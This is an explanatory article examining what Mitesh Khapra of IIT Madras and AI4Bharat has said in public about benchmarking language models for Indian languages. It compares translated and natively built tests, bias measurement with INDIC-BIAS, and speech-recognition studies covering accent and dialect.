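# Mitesh Khapra's public talks on evaluating language models for India

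## What Khapra has said, and where

Mitesh Khapra is a professor of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai. In 2019 he co-founded AI4Bharat, a lab at the institute that builds open datasets, models and tools for Indian languages. According to his IIT Madras staff page, his research aims to bring AI for those languages to parity with English, and his specialities include metrics for scoring machine-written text. He joined the institute from IBM Research India, where he worked on machine translation and deep learning, according to People Matters' *Why IIT’s Mitesh Khapra stands with Musk and Altman* (2025). His lab has recorded thousands of hours of speech across nearly 500 districts, in all 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. AI4Bharat supplied about 80% of the data behind Bhashini, the Indian government's programme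 for digital services in local languages.

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. Developers compare LLMs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A translated benchmark contains questions written in one language, usually English, and then translated into others, such as Hindi or Tamil. People associate Khapra with the argument that translated benchmarks miss Indian culture, mixed-language speech and dialect. On this view, India needs natively built benchmarks, made from Indian material and questions from the start. It also needs human verification, in which people competent in the language and the subject check every item.

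*Indic LLM-Arena* (Khan, 2025), a post on AI4Bharat's website, gives an example of the cultural problem. A bottle of wine is a common Western answer to what makes a good housewarming gift, but sweets or an idol of Ganesha would be far better for a Grah Pravesh, the Hindu ceremony on entering a new home. Khan is discussing a model's answer, but the same mistake can enter a translated benchmark, because the translator usually keeps the original answer key.

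Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages in one sentence or conversation. Khan's example is "Bhai, woh naya restaurant ka review accha hai kya?", which asks whether a new restaurant has good reviews and uses two English nouns in a Hindi sentence. Millions of Indians type this way, but a test in pure Hindi or pure English includes no such sentences.

Dialect is a separate difficulty. A man speaking standard Hindi says *main ja raha hoon* for "I am going". A speaker of Bhojpuri, which the Indian census counts under Hindi and which is not one of the 22 scheduled languages, may say *ham jaat bani*. *Ham* ordinarily means "we" in standard Hindi, so a system that does well on textbook Hindi can still misunderstand this speaker from the first word.

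No known talk by Khapra is devoted to evaluating LLMs. His spoken views on the subject are scattered across a seminar, a podcast, a magazine profile, a launch statement and a summit appearance, most of which are available only in other people's summaries. His papers cover evaluation in far more detail. Those listed at IIT Madras include work on Hindi accents, speech recognition for rural Bhojpuri women, bias in Indian contexts, and judge models, which are LLMs that researchers use to score other models' answers. But these are joint papers, some with more than a dozen authors, so they are better treated as evidence for the case than as a record of what Khapra has argued in public.

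### Bengaluru, September 2024

On 20 September 2024, Khapra gave a lecture at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, opening the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's Distinguished Seminar Series. The written record is the Centre's own summary, *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem*. It has no transcript, so most of the wording is the Centre's.

In the lecture, Khapra made a case for language technology in general. Two Indians picked at random have only a 36% chance of being able to talk to each other, according to the Centre, which cites the 2011 census but doesn't show how it calculated the figure. Khapra argued that nobody can ask people to choose between "going digital" and "staying regional". As of 2021, Indian languages lagged far behind others in machine translation, language understanding, speech recognition and speech synthesis. In its account, the Centre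 attributes this to a shortage of data and of open access to it.

The two remarks show that it matters a good deal whether the technology works in Indian languages, but they are not yet an argument about how to benchmark it. Someone could accept both the 36% figure and the refusal to make people choose, and still be content to test models on translated English questions.

Khapra's cost estimate bears on that matter more than it might seem to. Human-made data for all the scheduled languages, at one million sentences per language, 15 words per sentence and Rs 3 per word, would cost:

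22 × 1,000,000 × 15 × Rs 3 = Rs 990,000,000

That is Rs 99 crore (990 million rupees). The Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre gives it as the cost of a corpus for training speech recognition. Pricing speech by the word is slightly odd, but translators commonly charge that way, so the figure may have come from a slide about translation. Either way, it is the price of training data. The way around this cost, in the lecture, was to do what had already worked for English: gather a large amount of noisy web data, add a small amount of clean data made by hand, and train large multilingual models on the mixture.

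The next step is not Khapra's, but the arithmetic is simple. A benchmark needs far fewer sentences than a training corpus. Take 1,000 per language and leave everything else alone:

22 × 1,000 × 15 × Rs 3 = Rs 990,000

This comes to Rs 45,000 for each language, or Rs 9.9 lakh (a lakh is 100,000) for all 22, which is a thousandth of the training cost.

The comparison somewhat understates the cost of benchmarks, because three rupees buys a word of plain text, whereas a good test question needs a writer who knows the subject, a correct answer, often some plausible wrong answers, and a second person to check it all. If this made a test sentence 20 times as expensive, the total would rise to Rs 1.98 crore, still 2% of the estimate for training data. For the scheduled languages, then, the price of human labour is a weak reason to translate English tests instead of writing Indian ones.

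Testing dialects would cost far more than testing the 22 standard languages. At a government summit in New Delhi in July 2024, Mohit Sewak of the chipmaker NVIDIA put the number of Indian dialects at around 10,500, according to the summit report from the Global Partnership on AI, GPAI (2024). At Rs 45,000 each, small tests for all of them would cost about Rs 47 crore, nearly half of Khapra's training estimate, excluding the cost of subject knowledge and checking. Nobody proposes to test them all, so somebody still has to choose which dialects to leave out, even though a test set in the standard languages is cheap.

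The remark in the lecture closest to the case associated with Khapra is a complaint that earlier benchmarks used sentences translated from English. In the Centre's paraphrase, none of these benchmarks was source-original, meaning first written in the language under test. AI4Bharat had therefore made source-original benchmarks, with Hindi as the original language.

This looks like a complaint about machine translation tests rather than LLM tests in general. The Centre refers to sentences and their original language, which is how translation researchers describe their test sets, then immediately mentions a model that supports 22 Indian languages. That description fits IndicTrans2, the lab's translation system, which has a companion test set called IN22.

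Khapra's complaint has a precise meaning for translation benchmarks. If a benchmark tests translation from Hindi into English using Hindi sentences that were themselves translated from English, the Hindi will tend to follow English phrasing and deal with English subject matter, and the model only has to recover the original English. Sentences composed by a Hindi speaker are likely to be harder and closer to what users will type. An LLM benchmark can have the same stiff language, but the housewarming question goes wrong because the expected answer belongs to another country, even though the Hindi may be flawless. Khapra's recorded complaint covers stiff language, and applying it to answers from the wrong country is the reader's inference.

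A sentence written in Hindi and then translated into Tamil is source-original only for Hindi. Tamil speakers still get a translation, though from Hindi, which is culturally closer to them than English.

### A podcast and a magazine list, 2025

In 2025 Khapra spoke with Accel partner Prayank Swaroop on *Decoding AI*, the venture capital firm's podcast for founders and developers. The written record is Accel's episode description, *Building AI4Bharat*. According to it, the episode covers the story of the lab, its work on filling gaps in data and generating synthetic data, and why India needs its own AI infrastructure. The description mentions benchmarks only once, in a phrase about the team "competing with global benchmarks". The phrase is Accel's publicity copy, so it is weak evidence of Khapra's views either way. If anything, it points away from the case associated with him, since people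 don't usually boast of competing on benchmarks they think are broken.

Later that year, TIME named Khapra among the "Innovators" in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025). The Indian press picked up his remark in the profile about students. He said that fifteen years earlier, a typical doctoral student in India working on language technology would have chosen problems in English, but now that datasets exist, more of them choose problems specific to Indian languages. People Matters and Free Press Journal's *Who Is Mitesh Khapra?* word the remark slightly differently, so its exact wording is less certain than its meaning. Khapra was describing what researchers work on and drew no conclusion from it about tests.

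Two other statements from the same round of coverage are easy to mistake for Khapra's views on evaluation. Entrepreneur India's *Five Things to Know About Mitesh Khapra’s Work* (2025) reports him as saying that India must build its own solutions and stop depending entirely on foreign technology, which is a claim about who should build systems. NE Herald reported that Western models may perform well in Hindi and Bengali and worse in less well represented languages, but it did not attribute that claim about performance to him.

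### The Arena launch, November 2025

On 10 November 2025, AI4Bharat announced Indic LLM-Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. Google Cloud, which supplies computing credits for the project, publicised it the next day with a statement from Khapra. NE Herald published the fullest text of the statement. Khapra said AI4Bharat's mission is to build AI for India's specific needs, and that a critical part of this is a "neutral, standardised benchmark" for understanding how models perform across the country's many languages, which the Arena would provide.

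This is the only direct quotation about testing models that survives from any of these appearances. What Khapra calls for in it is compatible with translating benchmarks, the practice he is supposed to oppose. A translated benchmark can be neutral and standardised, arguably more standardised than a natively built one, since speakers of all 22 languages get the same questions and a developer can compare the scores directly. Khapra also uses the word "benchmark" loosely, since a site where users type whatever they like and vote on the replies has no fixed set of tasks. Khan presented the site on the lab's website as a remedy for relying on "static, automated benchmarks alone".

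The site's neutrality matters because Google makes the Gemini models and so has an interest in any ranking of LLMs. NE Herald reported that AI4Bharat would operate the site independently. Google Cloud calls the project a joint initiative with IIT Madras in the Bengali version of its announcement. Both descriptions can be true, but neither gives much detail about how independence works in practice.

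In its report on the launch, *Google Cloud powers IIT Madras' Indic Arena*, the news agency IANS credits a separate statement from IIT Madras, not Khapra, with the line "A model's ability to discuss a topic in perfect English is irrelevant" if the model fails to understand a farmer in rural Maharashtra, gives a culturally inappropriate answer to a user in Sikkim, or cannot parse a student's mixture of Tamil and English. The line is easy to mistake for Khapra's because it appears immediately after a quotation from him.

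The sentence appears word for word in the AI4Bharat post of the day before, which carries Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan's byline, so the line is Khan's. The examples of the farmer, the housewarming gift and the restaurant query are all Khan's, as is the further argument that standard safety tests overlook caste stereotypes and communal misinformation. Khapra may well agree with every word, but quoting these passages as his would misquote him. The two men's words are easy to confuse because Khapra's statement and Khan's post both open with "our mission" at AI4Bharat, and the two have written at least six papers together.

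### New Delhi, February 2026

Khapra spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The surviving account is a short Devdiscourse news item, *Ensuring Inclusive and Safe AI* (2026), which paraphrases him throughout and also covers Mati Staniszewski, co-founder of the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Khapra said that AI must work without bias across demographics and languages, especially in healthcare and education. He warned of the risks of relying on foreign-built systems and wanted control over how models used by government and hospitals are trained. He also discussed Bhashini's plan to support more dialects, beyond its current 22 languages.

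Devdiscourse does not report any comments from Khapra about benchmarks. His remark on dialects, which concerns which speech a public service should support, is the closest he comes in any of these appearances to the third part of the case. Testing whether the service succeeds seems a natural next step, and he may have said so at the event.

Others at the summit were more direct, including Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam AI. Two days before that report appeared, he argued that global benchmarks fail to reflect India's needs at the scale of its population. Business Today (2026) reported him saying that somebody in a Maharashtra village and somebody in Western Europe could feel very differently about things. This is close to the position that people attribute to Khapra, and Kumar's example of a Maharashtra village is easy to confuse with Khan's farmer. His argument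 is not quite independent support for that position, because he and Khapra are long-standing co-authors and his company stands to gain if buyers come to distrust global rankings.

Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India, from outside the lab, has stated the case more fully in public. Bali told the New Delhi summit of July 2024 that LLMs have an outsider's view of Indian culture and need an insider's, according to GPAI's summary. In a December 2025 keynote at a workshop on Indian-language benchmarks at IIT Bombay, Bali argued that evaluators often claim multilingual coverage while relying on English-centric benchmarks that miss cultural and linguistic realities (abstract in *Proceedings of the BHASHA Workshop 2025*, 2025). Bali proposed setting a test's goals together with the communities concerned and writing culturally grounded scenarios "beyond translation". Khapra was not among the invited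 speakers at the workshop.

In the other keynote that day, Monojit Choudhury of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence argued that no corpus can capture every variation of language and culture, and that whoever builds a dataset also decides what to leave out. Choudhury concluded that evaluators should test whether a model can adapt to an unfamiliar culture, and spend less effort checking its competence in a list of known ones. This is a serious objection to treating native construction as a complete answer, because a benchmark built in Chennai from Indian material may still work poorly for Sikkim. It is a much weaker reason to keep the translated tests, which leave out more.

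The February 2026 summit also produced the voluntary New Delhi commitments, which cover multilingual evaluation. In a Carnegie Endowment episode, Balaraman Ravindran described another product of the summit, a shared benchmark repository called Trusted AI Commons. Both support multilingual testing, but this should not count as support for writing original questions in each language, because a developer can evaluate a model in many languages, and fill a repository, using only translated English questions.

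The table sorts the five claims by who has made them in a talk or public statement. It excludes joint papers. Kumar counts as a colleague because of the shared publications.

| Claim | Khapra himself | Colleagues | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests miss Indian culture | Nothing on record | Khan, with the housewarming gift; Kumar, with the Maharashtra village | That Khapra has said so in public |
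| Tests miss code-mixing | Nothing on record | Khan, with the restaurant query | That Khapra has said so in public |
| Tests miss dialect | Discussed support for more dialects, in Devdiscourse's paraphrase | Khan invites users to try the Arena in their own dialects | That Khapra has asked for tests in dialect |
| Benchmarks should be natively built | Complained that earlier benchmarks were translations from English, in the paraphrase of the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre; apparently about machine translation | Khan calls existing benchmarks English-centric; Kumar faults global ones | That Khapra has extended the complaint to LLM tests |
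| People should check every item | Nothing on record; he endorsed a site where the public votes | Khan asks for human judgement, in the form of votes | That Khapra, Khan or Kumar has called for item-by-item checking |

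## Evidence from written tests: translated questions against Indian ones

A translated question can fail because the translation is bad or because the question is about somewhere else. In *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025), Kamath, Singla and colleagues at NVIDIA describe five Hindi tests they built from well-known English ones, and they print an example of each risk. One item asks how many oranges are good in a basket of 25 if one is bad, 20% are unripe, two are sour and the rest are good. The answer is 17 in any country, so the only risk is a bad translation. Another item asks, in Hindi, whether a passenger may take a baby into the Green Car of a Japanese bullet train. Even in perfect Hindi, that question would be an odd way to test how well a model serves people in Lucknow.

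Translation errors are common, but people can correct them. When annotators compared the machine's Hindi with the English for all 1,319 maths problems in the suite, they flagged about 10%. Comparisons such as "twice that amount" are easy to mistranslate, and doing so changes the problem. If half the flagged errors changed the answer, a perfect model would have scored about 95%, and the missing points would have looked like weakness in Hindi. The team corrected the errors, but correcting the translation could not give a problem like the one about the train an Indian setting.

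### How much of MMLU is foreign

Developers often test models in other languages with translations of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 annotators which ones required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. At least three people read each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. By that rule, 28% of the questions needed such knowledge.

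The paper's introduction describes the 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures. That is a slight overstatement, since annotators could choose any part of the world, but 86.5% of the culture labels were Western and 4% were South Asian. Among questions needing geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%).

It is easy to misread the 84.9% as a share of the whole test. About two-thirds of the culturally sensitive questions needed geographical knowledge, so the share of the full sample is roughly:

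0.28 × 0.67 × 0.85 ≈ 0.16

About one question in six depends on knowing something about North America or Europe as a place. Annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. The complaint about missing Indian context is therefore much stronger for a translated history test than for a translated physics test, where the main concern is the translation itself.

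Most of the harm from translated questions comes from what they leave out about India. A question about the US Supreme Court has the same correct answer in Hindi as in English, and a model that knows nothing about India's Supreme Court loses no marks. Khan's housewarming example is worse, because the expected answer is wrong for India. MMLU's "moral scenarios" avoid that problem because their instructions specify US moral standards, which makes them questions about America. The annotators recorded what knowledge each question needed but did not count how many answers would change in India.

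Singh and colleagues also argue that the foreign questions distort rankings. They ranked 14 models on the full sample, then separately on the culturally sensitive part and on the remainder. The sensitive part produced an average of 5.7 changes of rank, and the remainder 3.4. I would expect a gap like this even if culture made no difference, because the remainder is 72% of the full sample and so its ranking should be close to the full one. Humanities questions also make up 56% of the sensitive part but only 10% of the remainder, so a model that is better at history than at maths will change rank for reasons unrelated to America. The count of foreign questions is much firmer evidence than the change in rankings.

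The team released an improved MMLU in 42 languages, including four of India's scheduled languages: Bengali, Hindi, Nepali and Telugu. Professional translators and volunteers corrected the text for many of the languages. The dataset keeps the American questions but labels them, so that evaluators can report results on them separately from the rest.

### What AI4Bharat built

AI4Bharat's own tests don't follow a strict rule against translation. The clearest example is IN22, the lab's machine translation test. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023), on which Khapra is the corresponding author, lists English as the original language of all three of IN22's parts, which together contain 2,527 sentences. The test's Hindi is therefore translated from English, the weakness he reportedly complained about. The summary of his IISc seminar describes the lab as making benchmarks from text originally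 written in Hindi, so either the summary garbled his point or he was speaking of another test.

The subject matter, though, is largely Indian. Of the sentences, 512 come from Wikipedia and another 512 mainly from Indian government websites and digital libraries. In-house experts wrote the other 1,503 in English, as everyday conversations in Indian settings. Translators then put everything into all 22 scheduled languages without machine help. To catch cheating, the team compared each batch with the output of several translation systems, including Google's and Microsoft's. A batch copied from one system would match it much more closely than the others, so the team gave any batch with a gap of more than 10 points on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, to another translator.

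IndicXTREME, an earlier set of nine language-understanding tasks, is more of a mix of Indian and translated material. Khapra co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022). Its question-answering task has 18,579 questions in 11 languages, based on Wikipedia articles about Indian culture and history. Its commonsense reasoning task is an English test that people translated into 18 languages. For the sentiment task, annotators wrote product reviews in English, and translators put them into 13 languages.

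The paper lists paraphrase detection among the tasks built without translation from English, but its description of that task starts with 1,001 English sentences, which were machine-translated into ten languages and then corrected by annotators. For the inference task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Khapra's team used an existing machine translation and had checked only part of it by publication. Doddapaneni and colleagues attribute the incomplete checking to cost and time.

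*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which Khapra did not co-author, comes closer to the ideal of a natively built test. A team from AI4Bharat and IBM Research collected its 79,617 multiple-choice questions from more than 1,500 Indian competitive exams, including those for state civil services, police forces and railways. The questions cover 41 subjects and 11 languages, including English. Some are clearly specific to India, such as one about a decision on education that the Maharashtra government took on 24 November 2001. Others are Indian mainly in their names and currency, such as one in which Shyam earns Rs 12,000 a month and saves Rs 1,200, and the model must work out the percentages.

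The MILU paper sorts questions by subject and gives no figure for the share that concern India. The two largest subjects, engineering and physics, together have more than 9,000 questions, so a good deal of MILU uses Indian languages to test knowledge that isn't specific to India.

A quarter of MILU is also translated. Where a language had fewer than 100 questions in a subject, the team took questions from the English part of the collection and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translate them. The average hides a very uneven distribution:

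| Language | Questions | Translated from English | Share translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 4,099 | 3,411 | 83% |
| Malayalam | 4,321 | 3,354 | 78% |
| Odia | 4,525 | 3,100 | 69% |
| Gujarati | 4,827 | 2,755 | 57% |
| Bengali | 6,638 | 1,601 | 24% |
| Hindi | 14,837 | 115 | 1% |

MILU is fully native for Hindi, but its Punjabi questions are mostly machine-translated from Indian exam questions in English. Because the translated questions come from Indian exams, they avoid most of MMLU's foreign content. But they are a poor source of questions specifically about Punjab or Kerala, and people checked only a sample of the questions in each language.

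The scores are from 2024, and developers have long since replaced the models tested, so only the pattern is still of interest. GPT-4o had the highest average, 74.7%, where guessing would give about 25%. It scored 81.8% in English, 78.6% in Hindi and 70.1% in Odia. Open models did worse in arts and humanities, social sciences, and law and governance than in science. For example, one model adapted for Hindi scored 41% in science and 36% in arts and humanities.

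Verma and colleagues infer that the models' training data lacked Indian cultural material. That is plausible, but law may simply be harder than physics for these models. A better test would also include American law and European art, to see whether the same models showed a smaller gap. The gaps between languages are also hard to interpret, because the Odia and Hindi tests use different questions.

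### INDIC-BIAS, from template to score

Translation cannot make a bias test built around American racial groups suitable for India, because the test contains no Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025), on which Khapra is the last-named author, introduced INDIC-BIAS, a test built around 85 Indian identities: 24 castes, 12 religions and sects, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes.

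Annotators from different regions and communities listed stereotypes they knew from experience. Five sociologists then removed neutral statements, such as that Sikhs wear turbans, and helped choose situations in which prejudice might show. This gave more than 1,800 topics. The team wrote 50 sample scenarios for each task and had GPT-4o produce thousands more, leaving a blank for the identity. Trained annotators reviewed every generated template and rejected about 6% to 28%, depending on the task, leaving about 20,000. Of the lab's tests described here, this one comes closest to having people check every item.

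There are three tasks. In the plausibility task, a model gets two versions of one event and picks the more likely one. In the judgment task, it gets an ambiguous story involving two groups and picks who was responsible or who deserves the credit. In the generation task, it writes advice or another piece of text, which a judge model assesses.

One plausibility template describes a man from a ____ community who is caught picking a tourist's pocket in a market. For one pair, the team fills the blank with "Hindu" in one copy and "Muslim" in the other, then asks the model which version is more plausible. Nothing in the text favours either, so the model should refuse to choose. If it picks one, that group "wins" the match. The team tests all 66 possible pairs of 12 religious groups.

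The team then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each group a strength *s*, chosen so that the chance of group *i* winning against group *j* comes as close as possible to the observed results:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

A high rank in crime stories is evidence of bias only if the model picks the same group less often in other stories. Each bias topic therefore has favourable scenarios too. In the favourable version of chain-snatching, somebody stops the thief. A group's final score is its rank in the unfavourable scenarios minus its rank in the favourable ones, and a negative score means bias against it. For example, a hypothetical group that ranks 2nd for crimes and 9th for good deeds scores 2 − 9 = −7.

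The team ran 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. On the judgment task, Dalits and Chamars scored negatively on average across the models, while Brahmins and Iyengars scored positively. Biharis and people from the North East also scored poorly. In plausibility questions about crime, models chose Dalits in nearly 70% of their matches and Brahmins in fewer than 35%. The pattern differed for religion, where the larger religions tended to score negatively while Buddhists, Jains and Sufis scored positively.

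How often the models declined to choose depended heavily on the question's wording. Given unfavourable caste scenarios, GPT-4o declined in 90% of plausibility questions and 61% of judgment questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined in 8% of plausibility questions and 83% of judgment questions.

The main result on stereotypes is weaker than it looks. Models linked a group with its stereotype in over 50% of cases, and Nawale and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 33%, which assumes that a random model refuses a third of the time. A model that never refuses and picks between two groups at random would score about 50%. The smallest Llama never refused a plausibility question, and it scored within one percentage point of 50% for caste, religion, region and tribe. The difference between groups is better evidence. On stereotypes about lowly occupations, the rate was nearly 72% for Dalits and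 nearly 40% for Brahmins.

Every template printed in the INDIC-BIAS paper is in English, so the test appears to be Indian in content but English in language. That is enough to expose caste prejudice that an imported test would miss, but not to establish whether a model that refuses the pickpocketing question in English would also refuse it in Tamil.

### The case for translating

The best argument for translating a test is that its scores can be compared across languages. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in Hindi and 65% in Santali, and the translations are equally good, the questions cannot explain the gap, and a developer knows where to spend money. If the Santali is clumsier than the Hindi, the translation accounts for part of the gap. Gala and colleagues list comparability among IN22's advantages. Because IN22 has every sentence in all 22 languages, they can also test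 translation in all 462 directions between them.

For OpenAI's IndQA, released in November 2025, 261 experts wrote questions natively in 12 languages rather than translating a shared set. Because the Bengali questions differ from the Tamil ones, researchers can use IndQA to rank two models in Tamil, but not to show that a model is better at Tamil than at Bengali.

The other argument is about cost. The NVIDIA team reports that five annotators took ten weeks to write 848 Hindi prompts. If they worked full time, that is about 17 prompts per person per week. At that pace, writing 1,000 prompts in each of the 22 scheduled languages would take about 1,300 person-weeks, or 25 years for one person. A government or a large company could easily pay for that, but a university lab might reasonably hesitate, particularly if it could not finish checking one translated test.

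Kamath and colleagues took a middle course, writing new questions where culture mattered most and translating the rest:

| Hindi test | Items | How the team made it | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval-Hi, following exact instructions | 848 | Written for India | People wrote every item |
| MT-Bench-Hi, conversation | 200 | Four categories written for India, four translated | All translated items |
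| GSM8K-Hi, school maths | 1,319 | Machine translation | All items |
| ChatRAG-Hi, answering from documents | 5,948 | Machine translation | 5% or about 10%; the paper gives both |
| BFCL-Hi, using software tools | 2,251 | Machine translation | None |

It is sensible to write some items from scratch and translate others. One of the new prompts asks for an opinion on reforming Indian education, in Hindi, using the letter श at least six times, which could not have come from an English original. School maths loses little in a careful translation. But the suite relies more heavily on translation than the plan suggests, with new items making up fewer than a tenth of its 10,566. Nearly three-quarters of all the items were never checked by a person.

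Which model looks better can depend on the kind of test. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B beat Sarvam AI's Sarvam-M on the translated maths questions by 89.7% to 82.3%. On the Indian-themed instructions, Sarvam-M won by 71.6% to 68.1%. The Indian material may not explain this reversal, which might have happened in English too, because one test measures arithmetic and the other measures how well a model follows instructions.

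A test can cover Indian subjects and still be comparable across languages. IN22 does both, because it consists of largely Indian material translated into each of its languages. A lab could do the same with exam questions, and add a smaller set for each language on matters that only its speakers would know. The Malayalam set could include questions about Kerala's local government, for example, though its results would not be comparable with those in Punjabi.

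AI4Bharat has been working on a broader set of benchmarks called IndicLLMSuite. *Marking benchmarks*, a June 2026 article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, describes it as covering safety and everyday requests such as applying for licences or finding government schemes. Khan, who was interviewed rather than Khapra, said the suite would be out soon. The article's example of an Indian safety problem is whether a model would recognise fraud, such as scams that exploit India's UPI payment system and one-time passwords, or a suspicious request for someone's Aadhaar identity details. Translating an American question about bank fraud would be unlikely to produce either example.

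## Evidence from speakers, user votes and automatic judges

Written test questions with tidy spelling and an answer key don't reflect how real users mumble into cheap phones, switch languages mid-sentence and disagree about which answer is better. AI4Bharat has gathered evidence about such users from speech recordings, and it runs a public voting site to find out what they prefer. It has also studied whether judge models can replace the people who mark answers. Khapra co-wrote all the speech and judge-model papers below.

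### Accents and dialects

The lab's evidence on accent and dialect comes from speech recognition, the conversion of a recording into text. Researchers usually score it by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

One mistake in every five words gives 20%. Extra words count too, so a very bad system can score above 100%.

Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024) recorded 12.5 hours of speech from 132 people in 18 states for *LAHAJA*, a test of Hindi in many accents. Hindi was a second, third or fourth language for 122 of them. The speakers read out Wikipedia sentences and requests to a voice assistant, answered questions about their lives, and listed names, numbers and dates. A transcriber wrote down each recording, and a senior colleague checked the transcript.

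Google's Chirp had the lowest error rate of the four outside systems, at 22.3%, compared with 14.3% for the lab's best model. The lab's model did best with first-language speakers of Urdu and Sindhi (10.5%) and worst with Assamese speakers (20.5%). Only three Urdu, five Sindhi and six Assamese speakers took part, so a few unclear voices could account for much of that gap.

The lab's lead over Google is also less impressive than it looks, because the lab trained its models partly on recordings it had collected and transcribed the same way as the test recordings. Chirp's error rate was 17.3% on casual conversation but 52.3% on requests to government services, which contain many codes and scheme names. Some of those errors may just be different ways of writing a number or an English word.

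The LAHAJA speakers all spoke Hindi, so the study covers accent but not dialect. Joshi, George and colleagues (2025) studied Bhojpuri in *Recognizing Every Voice*. With help from local health workers, they recorded 277 women in villages in three districts of Uttar Pradesh. The test uses only 72 minutes of speech from 51 women, on health, farming, finance and government schemes. Transcription was the bottleneck because a transcriber typically got through 20 minutes of audio in a working day. At that rate, one person would need about 194 working days to transcribe all 64.8 hours, excluding checks.

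The team trained four models. The first, using 133 hours of existing Bhojpuri recordings, had an error rate of 33.8%. Adding real Hindi recordings lowered it only to 33.3%, while adding 200 hours of synthetic speech, half Bhojpuri and half Hindi, lowered it to 29.1%. Joshi and colleagues compare this with the best reported error rate for Hindi, 15%, but that figure comes from a different test that includes city speakers. The gap is due partly to dialect and partly to background noise, subject matter and a shortage of training data.

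Some of the sentences the women read aloud came from government websites and health questionnaires, and native speakers had translated them into Bhojpuri. A strict rule against translation would have excluded these sentences, although they are a sensible way to test whether a system understands a request about a government scheme.

A much larger study, *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), has since confirmed that Bhojpuri is harder for these systems than Hindi. It tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations by 36,691 speakers in 15 languages, with regions sampled in proportion to their population. The table gives some of the error rates, in per cent.

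| System | Hindi | Bhojpuri | Chhattisgarhi | Maithili | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 24.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Indic Conformer (AI4Bharat) | 8.2 | 35.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 60.4 | 72.5 |

The first three systems perform almost the same in Hindi, but for Bhojpuri speakers the lab's own model makes almost twice as many mistakes as Gemini. Scheduled status doesn't guarantee better performance, since Maithili is a scheduled language and fares about as badly as Bhojpuri.

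These results support the case about LLMs only indirectly. If a farmer speaks to an LLM through a separate transcription system that gets every third word wrong, the LLM receives a garbled question, and a typed benchmark will not detect the problem. But the studies do not show that an LLM would misunderstand the same question if somebody typed it correctly in Bhojpuri. Showing that would require giving the LLM questions in written or perfectly transcribed dialect and marking its answers.

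### Scoring mixed speech

Code-mixing makes even transcripts hard to score. When a Hindi speaker says "restaurant", the word can be written as रेस्टोरेंट or रेस्टॉरेंट, but conventional scoring counts only the spelling in the reference transcript as correct. Bhogale and colleagues therefore listed acceptable variants and counted any of them as correct.

In a statement printed in the *Benchmark Report* from Josh Talks, the Indian company that built the test with AI4Bharat, Khapra said that conventional word error rate can unfairly penalise code-mixed speech. This is the closest he comes on record to the code-mixing part of the case, though he was discussing a scoring rule for speech recognition, not LLM benchmarks.

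He also said that "we manually curated multiple spelling variants", but the paper describes a less manual process. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the 14 systems being tested, generated the variants and then pruned them, while people reviewed certain disputed passages.

People did far more work on the transcripts. A native speaker corrected a machine's first draft, and independent annotators then checked it six times. The draft may still have influenced the final transcript. For Assamese, Maithili, Odia and Urdu, the first draft came from Indic Conformer, which was also under test. Indic Conformer beat Gemini 3 Pro in exactly those four languages and lost to it in the other eleven. The team may have chosen Indic Conformer for those drafts because it was already strong there, so the pattern doesn't prove bias. But when a checker accepts the draft's version of a mumbled word, that version becomes the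 correct answer, and six checks of that kind are less reliable than one transcript typed from scratch.

The same test supplied the scores for Indic-Transcribe, a 1.2-billion-parameter speech model that Khapra introduced in August 2026, according to Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026). The developers' description of one version, *Indic-Transcribe-core*, lists 25 languages and reports spelling-tolerant error rates on Voice of India. That benchmark covers 15 languages, so at least ten of the 25 have no score from it. Khapra co-wrote the benchmark and is the public face of the model. Most of the test recordings are private, which stops outside developers from training on them, but outsiders have to trust that the model's own developers kept the recordings out of its training data.

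That arrangement could soon matter for LLMs, because AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched a wider Voice of India platform in August 2026. It is meant to cover LLMs, document processing, safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The partners call the platform independent, and it is independent of Google and OpenAI, but AI4Bharat also builds models.

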